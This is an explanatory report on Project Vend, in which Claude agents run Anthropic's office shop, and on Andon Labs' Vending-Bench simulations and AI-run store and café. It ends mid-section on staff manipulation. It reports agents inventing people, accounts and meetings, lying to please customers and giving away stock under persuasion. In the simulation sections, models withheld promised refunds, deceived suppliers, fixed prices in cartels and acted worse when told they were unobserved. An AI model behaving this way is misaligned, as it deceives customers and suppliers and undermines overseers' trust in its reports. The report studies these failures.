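# Project Vend, phase two: Anthropic's second report on AI agents running a shop

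## The office shop and its first phase

Project Vend is an experiment in which Claude, a large language model made by the AI company Anthropic, runs a small shop for the company's staff. Anthropic ran the experiment with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, and published its report on the second phase, *Project Vend* (2025), on 18 December 2025, under the same title as the first report. According to the second report, the shop lost money in its first phase but later made money, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. Anthropic staff and the Wall Street Journal reporters who tried the shopkeeper in their newsroom could still talk it into bad decisions.

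The shopkeeper is called Claudius, a name Anthropic chose only to distinguish it from Claude in its ordinary uses. It ran on standard models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in phase one and Sonnet 4.0, then Sonnet 4.5, in phase two. During phase two, the business expanded from San Francisco to New York and London, and two other agents joined Claudius, a manager named Seymour Cash and a merchandise designer named Clothius. The phases have no sharp boundary because the setup kept changing throughout.

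### How an order moves through the shop

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a program that lets the model act. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest kind as a loop in which the model calls a tool, receives the result, and calls the next one, working toward its task throughout. In phase one, Claudius had tools for searching the web, sending email, keeping notes, talking to customers on Slack (a workplace chat service) and changing checkout prices.

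The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation, defined Claudius's job. Claudius owned a vending machine and had to earn a profit from popular products bought from wholesalers. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. According to the prompt, a slot held about ten of a product and the storeroom about thirty, and Andon Labs would do physical work for an hourly fee and answer questions for free.

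The prompt and the tools are both part of the scaffolding, which is all the software around the model, including its memory and the rules for when it runs. A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at one time, called its context window, and several weeks of chat and orders would have exceeded it. So Claudius kept notes on things like its current balance and expected cash flow, and looked them up later. It lost any information that was no longer in the window and had not been saved in the notes.

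Suppose an employee asks for Swedish candy on Slack. Claudius searches for the product, emails wholesalers about supply and cost, and quotes her a price. If she accepts, Claudius orders the candy and the wholesaler ships it. At Claudius's request, someone from Andon Labs then collects the parcel and puts the candy in the shop. In phase one, the shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The employee takes her candy and pays on the iPad or through the payment app Venmo.

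People did part of the work of running the shop. In phase one, the email tool could not send real email, and Claudius was not told that Andon Labs was playing the wholesaler. Anthropic withheld a payment interface in phase two as well, so that Claudius had to go through a human before buying anything. CBS News reported that people reviewed purchase requests, stepped in when Claudius got stuck and did all the physical labour. Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers, and phase one went wrong on those decisions.

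### From a simulated machine to a real one

Andon Labs had already been testing Anthropic's models for dangerous capabilities when its founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, decided to build a public test of whether an agent could run a company. They settled on the simplest business they could think of. (The company has since moved on to AI-run stores and cafes, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, recounts.)

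Their simulation, Vending-Bench, came out in February 2025. The model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep its machine in place. It looks up real wholesalers and emails them, but a second language model writes the replies, drawing on real information about each firm. A formula simulates the customers, setting each day's sales by price, weekday, season, weather and the range of products, plus random noise. A run lasts 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is net worth, with unsold stock counted at wholesale cost.

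Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of $2,218 over five runs. The one human who tried the task worked for five hours and ended with $844. Sonnet's worst run ended at $476 with no sales. The model treated an order as delivered before it arrived, could not stock the machine, announced that the business was closed, and then reported the daily $2 charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. Other models also began to behave erratically after the same small mistake about delivery times, which a person would have fixed by checking again later.

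Backlund and Petersson tested whether the agents broke down because their context windows had filled up. Across nine models, they found almost no correlation (0.167) between the day the memory was full and the day sales stopped. But when they varied the memory of one small model, the versions with more memory did worse. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview with both founders, Backlund later recalled the main lesson as being that very full context windows crash models, which is a stronger claim than the paper's data support.

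The founders then wanted to try the same thing with a real machine, partly because it sounded like fun. They expected people to vandalize a machine in a public place, so they pitched the idea to their contacts at Anthropic, who gave them space. They reused almost all the simulation's code, replaced the simulated parts, and had a first version in about three days.

Anthropic ran the shop because a model's usefulness to the economy depends on how long it can work without a person intervening, and because an agent that can reliably earn money could also earn it for criminals or gather resources without human oversight. Logan Graham heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in the company's models. He told the Wall Street Journal, in an article that To Vima reprinted, that a vending machine was the simplest real-world version of a business.

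Andon Labs later used its experience with the real machines to make a new version of the simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*. It keeps the $500 starting balance and the $2 daily fee, runs for a simulated year, and scores models only on their final bank balance. It adds suppliers who overcharge or substitute goods, late deliveries, and unhappy customers who demand refunds. Models now do far better on it than the office shop's 2025 results would suggest. GPT-6 Astra led the table in September 2026 with an average balance of about $15,500.

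### Phase one: a month of trading at a loss

Anthropic published the first report, *Project Vend* (2025), on 27 June 2025. It covered about a month and concluded that Anthropic would not hire Claudius to run an office vending business.

Claudius did some of the work well. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch goods. When another suggested taking pre-orders for unusual items, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service. It also refused dangerous requests, which customers made from the start because they tested Claude for a living or worked alongside people who did. *What Is Claude?*, a New Yorker article by Lewis-Kraus, lists methamphetamine, broadswords and flails among the items Claudius declined to stock.

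The special orders departed from the plan. Backlund had imagined an agent that studied its sales figures, tried new snacks and bought more of whatever sold. Petersson would have liked it to wait until, say, five other people had asked for an item before stocking it. Instead, Claudius behaved like an assistant and looked for nearly anything a customer requested.

One employee asked Claudius for a tungsten cube as a joke. Tungsten is so dense that even a one-inch cube is surprisingly heavy. Other employees joined in, and according to TIME, Claudius ordered about 40 cubes and sold most of them at a loss. It had quoted prices without first finding out what the cubes cost.

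Discounts hurt the shop more slowly. Customers talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, and other customers then used those codes to argue down prices they had already been quoted. Kevin Troy of the Frontier Red Team told TIME that appeals to fairness worked especially well, such as asking for a code because a colleague had one. Claudius also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. One employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when 99% of the customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius praised the point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

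Claudius also missed chances to make money. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price in response to high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a type of citrus fruit. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero even after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to the shop had it for free. For a time, it also told customers to send their payments to a Venmo account that it had made up. When a model presents something it made up as fact, this is called a hallucination.

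Anthropic published a chart of the loss, which runs from 13 March to 17 April 2025 according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. Accounts differ slightly on the final figure. TIME, which saw the research before publication, reports that the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800. Inc.'s *That time AI ran a passive income small business* gives around $770, and AI Weirdness' blog post *When a chatbot runs your store* gives $750. Claudius therefore lost between a fifth and a quarter of its capital.

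Much of that loss seems to have come in a single day. AI Weirdness reads the chart as a slow recovery from $850 to $900 and then a drop to $750. That drop is about 17%, the same as the one-day fall in April that Lewis-Kraus attributes to a fire sale of tungsten cubes. Without the cubes, the shop would still have lost money, but less.

### The episode of the blue blazer

The strangest failure began on the afternoon of 31 March 2025, when Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, although nobody by that name worked there. When a real employee said so, Claudius threatened to look for another restocking service. Overnight it wrote that it had signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. It also insisted that it had phoned Andon Labs' main office to complain. Backlund replied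 that it had probably hallucinated the call, since the company had no main office.

The next morning Claudius promised customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, Claudius responded with a string of emails to Anthropic's security team. It was 1 April, and Claudius eventually used the date to explain its behaviour. Its notes recorded a meeting with security that never took place, where it supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It gave this explanation to the puzzled staff and went back to selling snacks.

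Anthropic does not know what caused this episode or why it ended. Parts of the setup were misleading. For instance, Claudius was told it was using email when its messages went through Slack, but nobody has shown that this was the cause. Because the episode happened only once, we can't tell much from it about how often an agent would behave this way. But a better stock list probably would not have stopped Claudius from claiming to own a blazer, so it is harder to blame all of phase one's problems on a lack of business tools.

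### The repairs Anthropic proposed

Anthropic was nonetheless optimistic. It traced many of the mistakes to insufficient scaffolding, and suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant customers' requests. It suggested firmer prompts and having Claudius regularly review how the business was doing. To help with memory and research, it proposed better search tools and a customer relationship management (CRM) system, a database for tracking dealings with each customer. In the longer term, it suggested training a model for business with reinforcement learning that rewarded sound decisions and penalised sales below cost. It also expected newer models to be more capable and to cope better with long histories. For these reasons, and because an AI would only have to compete with human performance at a lower cost in some cases, Anthropic thought AI middle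 managers were "plausibly on the horizon".

Evidence from between the two phases supports the diagnosis better than it supports the easy fixes. By late August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of several companies and had run them on six different models. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of the agents had made a meaningful profit and all of them went to great lengths to please customers, so the weakness was not unique to Sonnet 3.7. Some agents gave discounts after explicit instructions not to, which suggests that firmer prompts may not work. However, reminding an agent of its profit goal mid-conversation did help bring it back into line.

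AI Weirdness, writing after the newsroom test, doubts that the problem will go away. On this view, a language model is improvising and follows its instructions only while that is the most likely way for the conversation to continue, so a customer who can redirect the conversation can change how the model behaves.

Phase two tried much of Anthropic's list: newer models, rewritten instructions, a CRM and better search. Anthropic still did not train a model for shopkeeping, and it added no new defences against customers who set out to trick the AI.

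## New models, tools and procedures, and what the sales figures show

Phase two used newer models, first Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic expected to do the whole job better. This was the most general of the changes, while the tools are easier to match to specific failures. Anthropic did not report how the two models compared with each other in the shop.

### What each tool was for

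After the losses on tungsten cubes, Anthropic changed the inventory system so that it always displayed what Claudius had paid for each item. Claudius no longer had to remember to look up the cost. This made sales at a loss less likely, but Claudius could still charge less than the cost shown.

The customer database, or CRM, gave Claudius a structured record of customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders, so it no longer had to rely on its own notes. If a customer asked about a parcel two weeks later, Claudius could look up the order instead of guessing.

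Claudius could already search the web, but now it also had a browser. It could open a supplier's website, read the price and delivery time, and do longer research to compare suppliers. This was meant to help with special orders, where Claudius had been quoting prices for things it had never bought.

Another tool created payment links, so Claudius could collect the money before it ordered anything. Before, a customer could request something obscure and then change her mind, and the shop would be left with an item nobody else wanted. The links should also have made it harder for Claudius to send customers to an invented Venmo account, as it had done in phase one. Anthropic mentions only the risk from dishonest customers.

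Claudius could also make online forms to collect feedback, and it could set reminders for itself. Reminders are useful because a language model does nothing between the times the software calls it. A reminder can prompt an agent to check again on a late order, which some models in Vending-Bench had failed to do.

People chose these tools, which is probably best for now. Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that models are bad at working out which tools they need. When asked to build their own tools for a business much like the vending machine, the models tended to produce elaborate inventory systems with features they did not need, and did not improve them step by step.

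Anthropic gave the agents no special training for shopkeeping and added no new classifiers, which are separate programs that screen messages for attempts to trick a model. A person still had to approve each purchase, though that restriction seems to have loosened since. The founders said that by spring 2026 the agents could buy things from Amazon by operating a computer, and that Claudius had completed a checkout itself.

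### One agent in several conversations

The founders also described a change that is not on Anthropic's list of tools. In phase one, a single agent handled every conversation. Backlund gave the example of ten Slack threads open at once, each with a different request. Messages arrived in no particular order, so the agent had to jump between one customer's order and another's research, which he said made for very bad service.

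To manage many conversations at once, Andon Labs set up several branches of the same agent to run in parallel. Each branch handles one thread and has its own context, so the context of a branch looking for Scottish soft drinks doesn't include the text of nine other conversations. The branches share some memory, and customers still feel they are talking to one Claudius.

This fixes the crowding but creates a risk that a single agent does not have. Each branch has only the information about the others that reaches the shared memory, so two branches could promise the same last can to two people. A common inventory and customer database should help with that, which may be one reason the tools were more useful together than any of them would have been alone. The founders did not say how often such mix-ups happened.

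### Checking before quoting

In phase one, Claudius tended to answer a request for a new product with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In phase two, Anthropic instructed it to check both with its research tools before answering. Anthropic counts this simple procedure among its most effective changes.

Suppose an employee asks for a case of melon soda. Claudius guesses a price of $20 and promises delivery in three days, and she accepts. The case turns out to cost $18 plus $9 for shipping, and it takes eight days to arrive, so the shop loses $7 and the soda is five days late. Under the new procedure, Claudius looks up the price, shipping charge and delivery time before it replies. The total cost is $27, so it quotes $36 and nine days, which leaves a day for unpacking. She may decide not to order at the higher price and with the longer wait, but then the shop loses nothing.

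The order of the steps matters because once Claudius has named a price, the customer can hold it to that price, and an agent trained to be helpful will tend to honour it. If Claudius checks first, the price it quotes is realistic from the start. Anthropic compares the procedure to bureaucracy in a human company, where a checklist preserves what the organisation has learned from earlier mistakes.

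The requirement to look up prices was still only an instruction, and Andon Labs' agents had ignored instructions about discounts before. Claudius may have followed this one because looking up a price does not require it to disappoint anybody. Once it has found the cost, it can use that to justify a higher price without having to refuse a request. Anthropic also says that better prompts reduced unwise discounts, so firm instructions may have helped there too, but it did not test either effect separately.

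### What the sales figures show

Anthropic's main financial result is that weeks with a negative profit margin, when the shop's costs exceeded its revenue, largely disappeared as phase two went on. On this measure, phase two was clearly better than phase one.

It is harder to tell how much money the shop made, because Anthropic published the results as charts and the accompanying text does not give total revenue, total profit, the number of orders or the result for any single location. One chart tracks the business over time and marks when the CRM and the new machines arrived. Another shows combined profits for all locations, and two more show the number sold and the profit margin for each of the 15 best-selling products.

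Anthropic does not explain which costs it counted, so it is unclear whether it subtracted Andon Labs' hourly fee for physical work or the cost of running the models from the phase two profits. For a shop this small, either could turn a profit into a loss.

The few revenue figures in the text come from messages between the agents. In one, Seymour Cash, the manager agent, put the day's revenue at $408.75 and revenue for the third quarter so far at $2,649.20, against a target of $15,000. It then gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, but the correct figure is $12,350.80. The error is small, but it is a good reason not to treat the agents' messages as accounting records.

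The Decoder took the report to mean that the shop was now profitable, which fairly describes most of the later weeks. But the total can be positive even if one machine loses money, and a profitable week can make only a few dollars. Anthropic joked that the shop was expanding abroad before it could reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

### Why the shop improved

Anthropic changed the models, tools, instructions and locations during the same few months, and kept adjusting the setup throughout. It had no second shop running the old version for comparison. Anthropic ranks the checking procedure among its most effective changes, but it based this on the judgement of people who watched the shop closely, not on a measurement of the procedure's effect.

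The customers also changed. According to Anthropic, it helped that its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. This makes it hard to credit the software for the better results, since a shop that loses money because people talk its prices down will do better when they stop, even if the shopkeeper's judgment hasn't improved. The new offices complicate the comparison further because they brought in people who had not yet tried haggling, but also more ordinary customers who just wanted a drink.

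The shop was also so small that avoiding a few unprofitable sales could turn a losing month into a profitable one. A single day of selling tungsten cubes seems to have caused much of the phase one loss.

Vending-Bench 2 helps to separate these causes because Andon Labs gives every model in it the same instructions and tools, so differences in score come mostly from the models. The founders told Latent Space that early models often broke down partway through the simulation, whereas newer ones now survive the full simulated year. This suggests that the upgrades to Claudius's model contributed to the shop's improvement. However, the simulation's buyers follow a formula and never ask for the discount a colleague got, so it cannot show whether a newer model is better at resisting Anthropic's staff.

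Newer models alone were probably not enough, since none of the office agents that Andon Labs reviewed in August 2025 had made a meaningful profit, whichever model they ran on. But Backlund said in 2026 that since moving to a later Sonnet model, Claudius had become better at avoiding prices that were too low and had less need of a manager to watch its margins.

The strongest argument for the tools and the checking procedure is that they address the particular way the shop lost money. Claudius had sold things below cost because it did not know the cost, and the new procedure required it to check. This very likely had some effect on orders from customers who were not trying to trick it. The published results are not enough to determine how much of the profit came from this and how much came from better models or from colleagues who had grown bored. A fairer test would have run the old and new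 versions side by side in similar offices, or introduced the changes one at a time, several weeks apart.

### From one fridge to several cities

The expansion began because Anthropic's employees outside San Francisco felt left out. Claudius opened shops in the New York and London offices, and San Francisco got a second machine. A larger setup with shelves replaced the original fridge, and Andon Labs designed a newer machine with drawers because so many people ordered odd, custom items.

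Andon Labs also installed machines elsewhere. Petersson said in 2026 that most AI labs had one running a version of Claudius. These labs include OpenAI and xAI, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. The machines appeal to the labs partly because their researchers chat with their own models in an unfamiliar setting and see behaviour that ordinary tests would miss.

By then, Andon Labs thought vending machines had become too easy for the best models, according to Petersson's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The founders say essentially the same agent runs the vending machines, the store and the café, but with different underlying models.

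The store's agent, Luna, runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to SFist (2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and told Luna to spend less than $100,000 and make a profit, though the founders did not expect the business to be lucrative. Luna hired two people, whom Andon Labs formally employs with guaranteed pay, according to Fortune (2026). It then forgot to schedule any staff for opening day. Later it lost track of its scheduling tool, began keeping the rota in its own notes, and closed the store at weekends, explaining when asked that the team needed a rest. According to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026), Luna dismissed a worker in August who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after forgetting the policy it had written. By September, $60,000 of the $100,000 remained and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate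 article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Andon Labs also opened a waiting list in September for outsiders who want to run organisations on its platform.

The café's agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. By May, the café had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, much of which had gone on one-time setup costs, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Mona had also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that were not in any dish on the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited context window, saying that Mona forgets old orders once they drop out of it (Landymore, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, 2026). *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that in November the café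 was still not making a profit. It had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days the cost of running Mona matched or exceeded the takings.

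## The manager agent and the merchandise agent

In phase one, a single agent, Claudius, dealt with every customer and made every financial decision, and it rarely turned anyone down. In phase two, Seymour Cash became Claudius's manager, and a third agent, Clothius, took over custom merchandise. Anthropic considers Clothius the more successful addition and suspects that Seymour may have made things worse.

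### A manager to say no

Petersson told Latent Space that the founders added a manager because Claudius was not putting the shop's finances first. When somebody asked for a free item, Claudius said yes because that was the helpful answer. The founders prompted the manager, a second agent, as strongly as they could to act like a capitalist and put profit first. Anthropic hoped this would put more pressure on Claudius to perform and make it give fewer discounts and free items.

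Seymour set goals for Claudius using a tool for "objectives and key results", a method companies use to attach measurable targets to a broad aim. Anthropic's examples are selling 100 items in a week and making no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report back in the agents' Slack channel, where they also discussed strategy.

The message with the faulty subtraction, mentioned earlier, shows how Seymour managed. Seymour congratulated Claudius on the day's revenue of $408.75, which it put at 208% of target, so the daily target must have been about $197. It then reported progress toward the quarterly goal and stated two rules: Seymour had to approve all financial decisions, and Claudius could not price anything below a 50% margin. Seymour also told Claudius to watch tungsten quotes, and ended the message with "Build the empire."

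The margin rule was strict. Margin usually means the share of the price left after costs, so a case of soda that cost the shop $27 would have to sell for at least $54. Seymour, the agent responsible for keeping the finances in order, made a harmless arithmetic mistake. It correctly calculated that the shop had reached 17.7% of its quarterly target, but understated the remaining gap by $63.55.

### Fewer discounts and more refunds

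After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Seymour also denied more than 100 requests from Claudius to be lenient with a customer, but it approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the requests. Meanwhile, the number of refunds tripled and the number of store credits doubled.

A discount reduces what the shop earns on a sale, but Anthropic points out that a refund or a credit gives up the revenue entirely. We can't tell whether Seymour saved money overall, because Anthropic did not publish how much each kind of concession cost before Seymour was introduced.

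The published percentages are consistent with either a net saving or a net loss. Let D, G, R and C be the weekly cost of discounts, free items, refunds and store credits before Seymour, and assume the average size of each stayed the same. The shop then saves 0.8D + 0.5G a week and loses an extra 2R + C. If it had been losing $100 on discounts, $40 on free items, $10 on refunds and $10 on credits, it would save $100 and lose an extra $30, leaving it $70 better off. If the amounts had been $50, $20, $30 and $20, it would save $50 and lose an extra $80, leaving it $30 worse off.

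The real calculation would be more complicated. Some refunds were probably justified, since a customer whose order never arrives should get her money back, and a shop that takes more orders will also give more refunds. Seymour wasn't the only reason discounts fell either, because Anthropic had also improved the prompts and its staff were getting tired of haggling. The high approval rate is still worrying, because the founders had brought in a manager to deal with Claudius's excessive leniency, so Claudius probably didn't limit its requests for leniency to deserving cases.

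Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money in spite of its manager. Its video about the project is slightly more favourable to the manager. In Learning Library's transcript of the video, *When AI Runs a Vending Business*, a speaker says that the business stabilised after the new agents arrived and their architecture changed. But that remark covers Seymour, Clothius and the other changes together, so it is weaker evidence about Seymour than the written report's figures.

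### Why the check was weak

A second agent is most useful when it catches mistakes that the first one misses. Suppose each of two agents would approve one in five bad requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one bad request in 25 gets past both. If they approve exactly the same bad requests, one in five still gets through, and the second agent adds cost without blocking any more of them.

Seymour and Claudius ran on the same model, and Anthropic says they shared many blind spots. In the video transcript from Learning Library, a speaker suggests that the CEO and store manager, both Claude, were "just too similar".

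Talking to each other seems to have made the two agents' views even more alike. Backlund told Latent Space that Seymour began as a tough manager who kept track of the margins. Then Claudius would explain that a customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount, and Seymour would agree to make an exception. After enough of these exchanges, they ended up with the same view. A customer who had persuaded Claudius therefore had Claudius arguing their case to the manager. Seymour was another language model and could be persuaded to make exceptions, unlike a fixed limit in the checkout software.

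Something similar happened in a deployment that Andon Labs described in August 2025 without naming the company. Two agents ran daily operations and a third acted as CEO. When a customer suggested stocking gym membership cards, an operations agent said this could bring in more than $500 a month at zero risk. The CEO agent repeated both claims and called the idea an "empire transformation", without asking where the $500 figure came from. Over several months, Andon Labs never saw an operations agent try to overrule or sidestep the CEO, but this respect for the hierarchy was little help when the CEO was as enthusiastic as the agents under it.

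### Conversations about eternal transcendence

Some mornings, the people running the project found that Claudius and Seymour had been chatting all night. In one published exchange, Seymour declared "eternal transcendence" and celebrated going from nothing to $527 and an "infinite pipeline" across four continents in 12 hours and 47 minutes. Claudius confirmed this at length and said it had documented the journey in 27 notes. The shop had machines on only two continents, in San Francisco, New York and London.

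Anthropic compares these conversations to the "spiritual bliss attractor state" in the Claude 4 system card, which describes that family of models and how Anthropic tested them. An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many different starting points. When testers let two copies of Claude talk freely, the conversations often drifted toward spiritual themes. A host of Latent Space recalled that the models also began talking in emojis. Seymour and Claudius were also two copies of Claude left alone together for hours, although they were still talking about revenue in the published exchange.

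Petersson guesses that the agents' own messages gradually fill the context and crowd out information from the outside world. Each agent then mostly responds to the other's enthusiasm, and at night no customers interrupt them.

These conversations wasted money because the founders paid for every token (a small piece of text that a model reads or writes). The same tendency could also interfere with the work. In the deployment Andon Labs described, customers once asked for refunds, which a person had to process, and nobody from Andon Labs responded for at least half an hour. The CEO agent began writing about a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and created many practically meaningless notes and tasks. Andon Labs found that, in extreme cases, this kind of escalation led agents to stop using their tools efficiently.

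More aggressive prompting eventually stopped Seymour's all-night rambling about transcendence. Instructions may have worked better here than they had for discounts because no customers were arguing against them.

### A separate job for Clothius

Merchandise was one of the most common requests at the time, so the founders made an agent called Clothius (a play on "Claudius" and "clothes") to handle it. Clothius had its own tools for putting images on physical objects and ordering the results. It mostly made T-shirts and hats, but its most popular custom product was an Anthropic-branded stress ball.

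Many of these products made a decent profit, according to Anthropic. The exception was a hat with the shop's own name, "Vendings and Stuff", which sold very cheaply for reasons Anthropic doesn't fully understand. Clothius even made money on some tungsten cubes, the product that had done so much damage in phase one. Making a profit on the cubes became much easier once Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could put logos on them itself.

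Anthropic thinks Clothius succeeded partly because its role was clearly separate from Claudius's, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drinks. This seems plausible. Seymour was only useful when it disagreed with Claudius, which it rarely did for long, but Clothius could help the shop by selling shirts at a profit, without having to disagree with anyone.

But Clothius also had an easier product to sell, because a stress ball with Anthropic's logo on it has no obvious price, while employees can compare the price of a Coke with the free one in the staff fridge. Anthropic did not test Claudius with the merchandise tools, so we can't tell how much of the profit came from having a separate agent and how much from the tools and the products.

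### Was Claudius too helpful?

Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' problems came from their training to be helpful. They made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice, rather than following market principles. Petersson told Latent Space, as a hypothesis, that "deep down they are still helpful assistants" however hard the founders prompt them to be something else, and that a long conversation between two agents brings this out.

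The explanation fits the free items and the manager's many exceptions. It also fits the lies that Andon Labs found in its 2025 deployments, nearly all of them told to please a customer. When Petersson asked one agent who made sure its prices were fair, it described a pricing team of four people and then invented names for them. That agent ran on an OpenAI model, so the problem was not specific to Claude.

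Other mistakes are harder to blame on helpfulness. In phase one, Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for a $15 six-pack, though accepting it would have pleased the customer and made a large profit. Seymour's subtraction error didn't help anyone either.

Andon Labs describes a "Happy Hour" that seems to have involved both problems. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 sold store credits worth $50 for $1 each. One customer bought $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The agent estimated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,000, against revenue of $40. It cancelled the orders after asking Andon Labs for guidance. Wanting to please people might explain a generous discount, but it doesn't explain selling a truck for $1, and Andon Labs also saw a lack of basic judgement.

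Newer models offer a partial test. In the Latent Space interview, published in June 2026, Backlund said the agents now divided the work quite nicely. Seymour ran new projects, such as a mystery box it wanted to sell, while Claudius handled everyday requests. This division is closer to the arrangement that worked with Clothius.

The agents still had trouble coordinating. Seymour once told Claudius to step away from a purchase because Seymour would handle it. Claudius had already started the checkout and hadn't read the message, and it cheerfully announced that the order was complete. Seymour replied that this was the third time Claudius had ignored its orders and that they would have to discuss Claudius's job.

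Petersson said that models with more reinforcement learning behaved less like assistants, which would support the idea that training caused the problem. But the newer models are also more capable in general, so they might have made fewer bad decisions even if they were just as eager to please. A better test would compare two equally capable models, only one of which was trained as an assistant.

### The opposite problem in the simulation

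In 2026, some Claude models running Vending-Bench's simulated business began to treat customers badly. The change started with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. When a simulated customer asked for a $3.50 refund on a faulty product, the model promised to pay but reasoned that every dollar mattered and never sent the money. In its review of the year, it listed "refund avoidance" among its successes and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars, according to Claude World. It also falsely told a supplier that it bought exclusively from them, and got a 40% price cut.

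Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several models operate machines at the same location and can email each other. Opus 4.6 recruited its three competitors into a price-fixing cartel. Futurism reports that the cartel set the price of water at $3.

The later models Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview also lied about refunds and fixed prices, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found only price-fixing in Opus 4.8, and less of it. However, Opus 4.8 was worse at running a shop. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run.

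Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 partly returned to the earlier behaviour. In a separate set of business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. In one run, it called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later proposed it as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud, though, when Andon Labs tried to get it to.

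Opus 5 followed in July. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, which draws on a TechCrunch report, says the model made up supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Over six Arena runs, it broke 11 truces with competitors and paid just $8.54 in refunds. However, according to TechFeed, it does not seem to have promised refunds it didn't intend to pay. Anthropic had announced a few days earlier that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models.

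A model could score highly without behaving badly. According to dataqbs (2026), Opus 4.7 deceived suppliers and customers when competing against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which won with clean tactics. In the Arena round of 24 July, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400 and Opus 5 with about $7,000. GPT-6 Astra led the Andon Labs leaderboard for the solo version in September 2026. On that leaderboard, Opus 5 averaged $11,182 over five runs and Opus 4.7 $10,937.

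### From the simulation back to the shop

These results make it hard to believe that Claude models are helpful assistants underneath in every situation. A model that gives a colleague a free tungsten cube on Slack may not be generous to a simulated customer who emails about a refund. However, the office shop and the simulation did not use all the same models. Sonnet 4.5 was used in both. It ran Claudius in the later part of phase two, where it was too soft on office customers, and in the simulation it was honest with competitors, turning down collusion because it prioritized ethics and integrity over short-term gains.

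The instructions also affect how models behave. Vending-Bench tells models that only their bank balance counts, and Claude World notes that Opus 4.6's prompt told it to do "whatever it takes". The founders told Latent Space that in tests on some models, more aggressive prompts led to more aggressive behaviour. When they told a model that only its ethics would count toward its score, the bad behaviour stopped.

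A simulation can therefore show what a model is able and willing to do under particular instructions, but it is much less useful for predicting how often an agent running a real shop would cheat. The simulated customer who never got her $3.50 could not complain to colleagues or post about it on Slack. The model faced no consequences for lying to her, whereas an agent in a real office would have to deal with the same customer again the next day.

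Models also often recognise that they are in a simulation. When the founders told a model that it was in one and that its actions affected nobody, it behaved even worse. It might therefore behave better with real customers, if it could reliably tell them from simulated ones. Petersson compared misbehaving in a simulation to killing someone in a video game, which doesn't worry us because people know it is a game. He said he wouldn't want to bet that models can always tell, and Backlund said this is why Andon Labs also tests them in the real world.

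## Manipulation by staff and by Wall Street Journal reporters

Anthropic reports that by late 2025, Claudius could reliably find items, set prices that left a margin and complete sales when customers acted in good faith. Staff who wanted to trick it still could, usually by telling it something that it did not check. They got it to end every message with a particular emoji, and tried to buy gold bars from it below the market price to resell.

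### The onion contract

A product engineer asked Claudius whether it would agree now on a price for a large amount of onions in January. Claudius and Seymour Cash both supported the idea. Seymour had found wholesale prices of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound, so it proposed a contract for 400 pounds at the midpoint of $0.65, or $260 in total. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January, and she and the shop would settle any difference from the contract price in cash.

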